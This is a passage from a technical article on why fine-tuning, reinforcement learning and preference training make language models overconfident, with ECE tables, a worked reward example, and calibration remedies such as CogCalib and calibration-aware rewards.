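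They then fine-tuned the model on five complete data sets, here in order of size. Winogrande tests common sense, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions. The last four columns are ECEs:

| Data set | Training examples | Test error | Fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of three | CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
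| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 13.1% | 4.8% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

Except on OpenBookQA, the ECE after fine-tuning is around nine tenths of the error rate or more, so the model was almost fully confident even in its mistakes. On Winogrande, where the two rows share a task and have equally large test sets, training on about four times as many examples lowered the ECE by 5.7 points. The starting model had already been post-trained, so some of the overconfidence may predate the fine-tuning, but that can't explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

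Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, treats a training example as familiar if its loss is below a threshold that they update during training. It penalizes high confidence on those examples only, in this table through label smoothing. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but it fell when they applied the penalty to all examples. Deleting familiar questions was unreliable, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

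The comparison probably overstates CogCalib's advantage over temperature scaling. A well-fitted temperature should bring average confidence close to accuracy on data of the same kind, yet temperature scaling left an ECE of 7.7% on BoolQ even with 1,000 validation examples. The advantage is more convincing under distribution shift. On MMLU's psychology questions, the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA had an ECE of 23.4%, or 21.3% after temperature scaling. CogCalib lowered the ECE to 14.8% with label smoothing and to 9.5% with a penalty on low entropy.

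Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more data sets than it worsened on.

### Rewards instead of a proper loss

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence without any overfitting, because its objective is different. The model generates responses, receives a reward for each, and learns to make the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the available information makes answer A correct with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

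$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The reward is linear in the probabilities, like the absolute error, so it favours an extreme prediction even with unlimited data.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that without an added term to preserve variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't require one fixed wording. A model is overconfident if it settles on one answer where several are plausible, even if its wording varies.

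They also measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 31.2% to 36.2%, although accuracy improved. The model was already very overconfident before this training, and GRPO moderately increased its overconfidence. Their confidence measure is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in a response, so it reflects certainty about the wording as well as the answer.

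The best evidence separating the two causes comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a third, which was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) after the same fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It uses no separate reward model, but like reinforcement learning, it doesn't minimize a proper loss on the answers. The supervised version's result indicates that fine-tuning with cross-entropy doesn't have to ruin calibration if it avoids overfitting. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version also had more training in total.

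*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that preference training harms calibration because the model's collapse onto preferred answers carries over to multiple-choice questions. It proposes further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field. Up to a certain level of performance, this can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. Beyond that level, restoring calibration requires an explicit penalty on the ECE.

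An alternative is to add a calibration term to the reward. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that do this and found that both lowered the ECE considerably but were less accurate than GRPO. They attribute this trade-off to conflicting gradients, because when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy also raises confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a different objective avoided the trade-off in two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy.

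Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of the token for "true" as the model's confidence. Post-trained models gave a higher probability when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn. Moving it to the user's turn, which requires no training, lowered confidence by 15.8 points and the ECE by 9.8 points on average. The reduction in ECE ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 25.2 for Gemma 3 4B.

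### Measurements on current models

Some 2026 benchmarks cover newer commercial models but test the probabilities that models state in their answers, not their token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models and cautions that the stated numbers may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated probabilities with exact ones in simulated cases from three domains. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in one domain and Sonnet 5.5 in the other two. A model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated while its token probabilities are overconfident, or the reverse, so these results don't show whether post-training still distorts token probabilities.

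*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (November 2026) measured the token probability of "Yes" when six open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen 3, assessed possible drug targets. The ECEs ranged from 4% to 13% and depended on the information in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding a dated graph of biomedical knowledge raised the ECE from 8% to 13%. Qwen 3 8B gave "Yes" almost no probability for any candidate, so its ECE of only 9% was the share of candidates for which "Yes" was correct.
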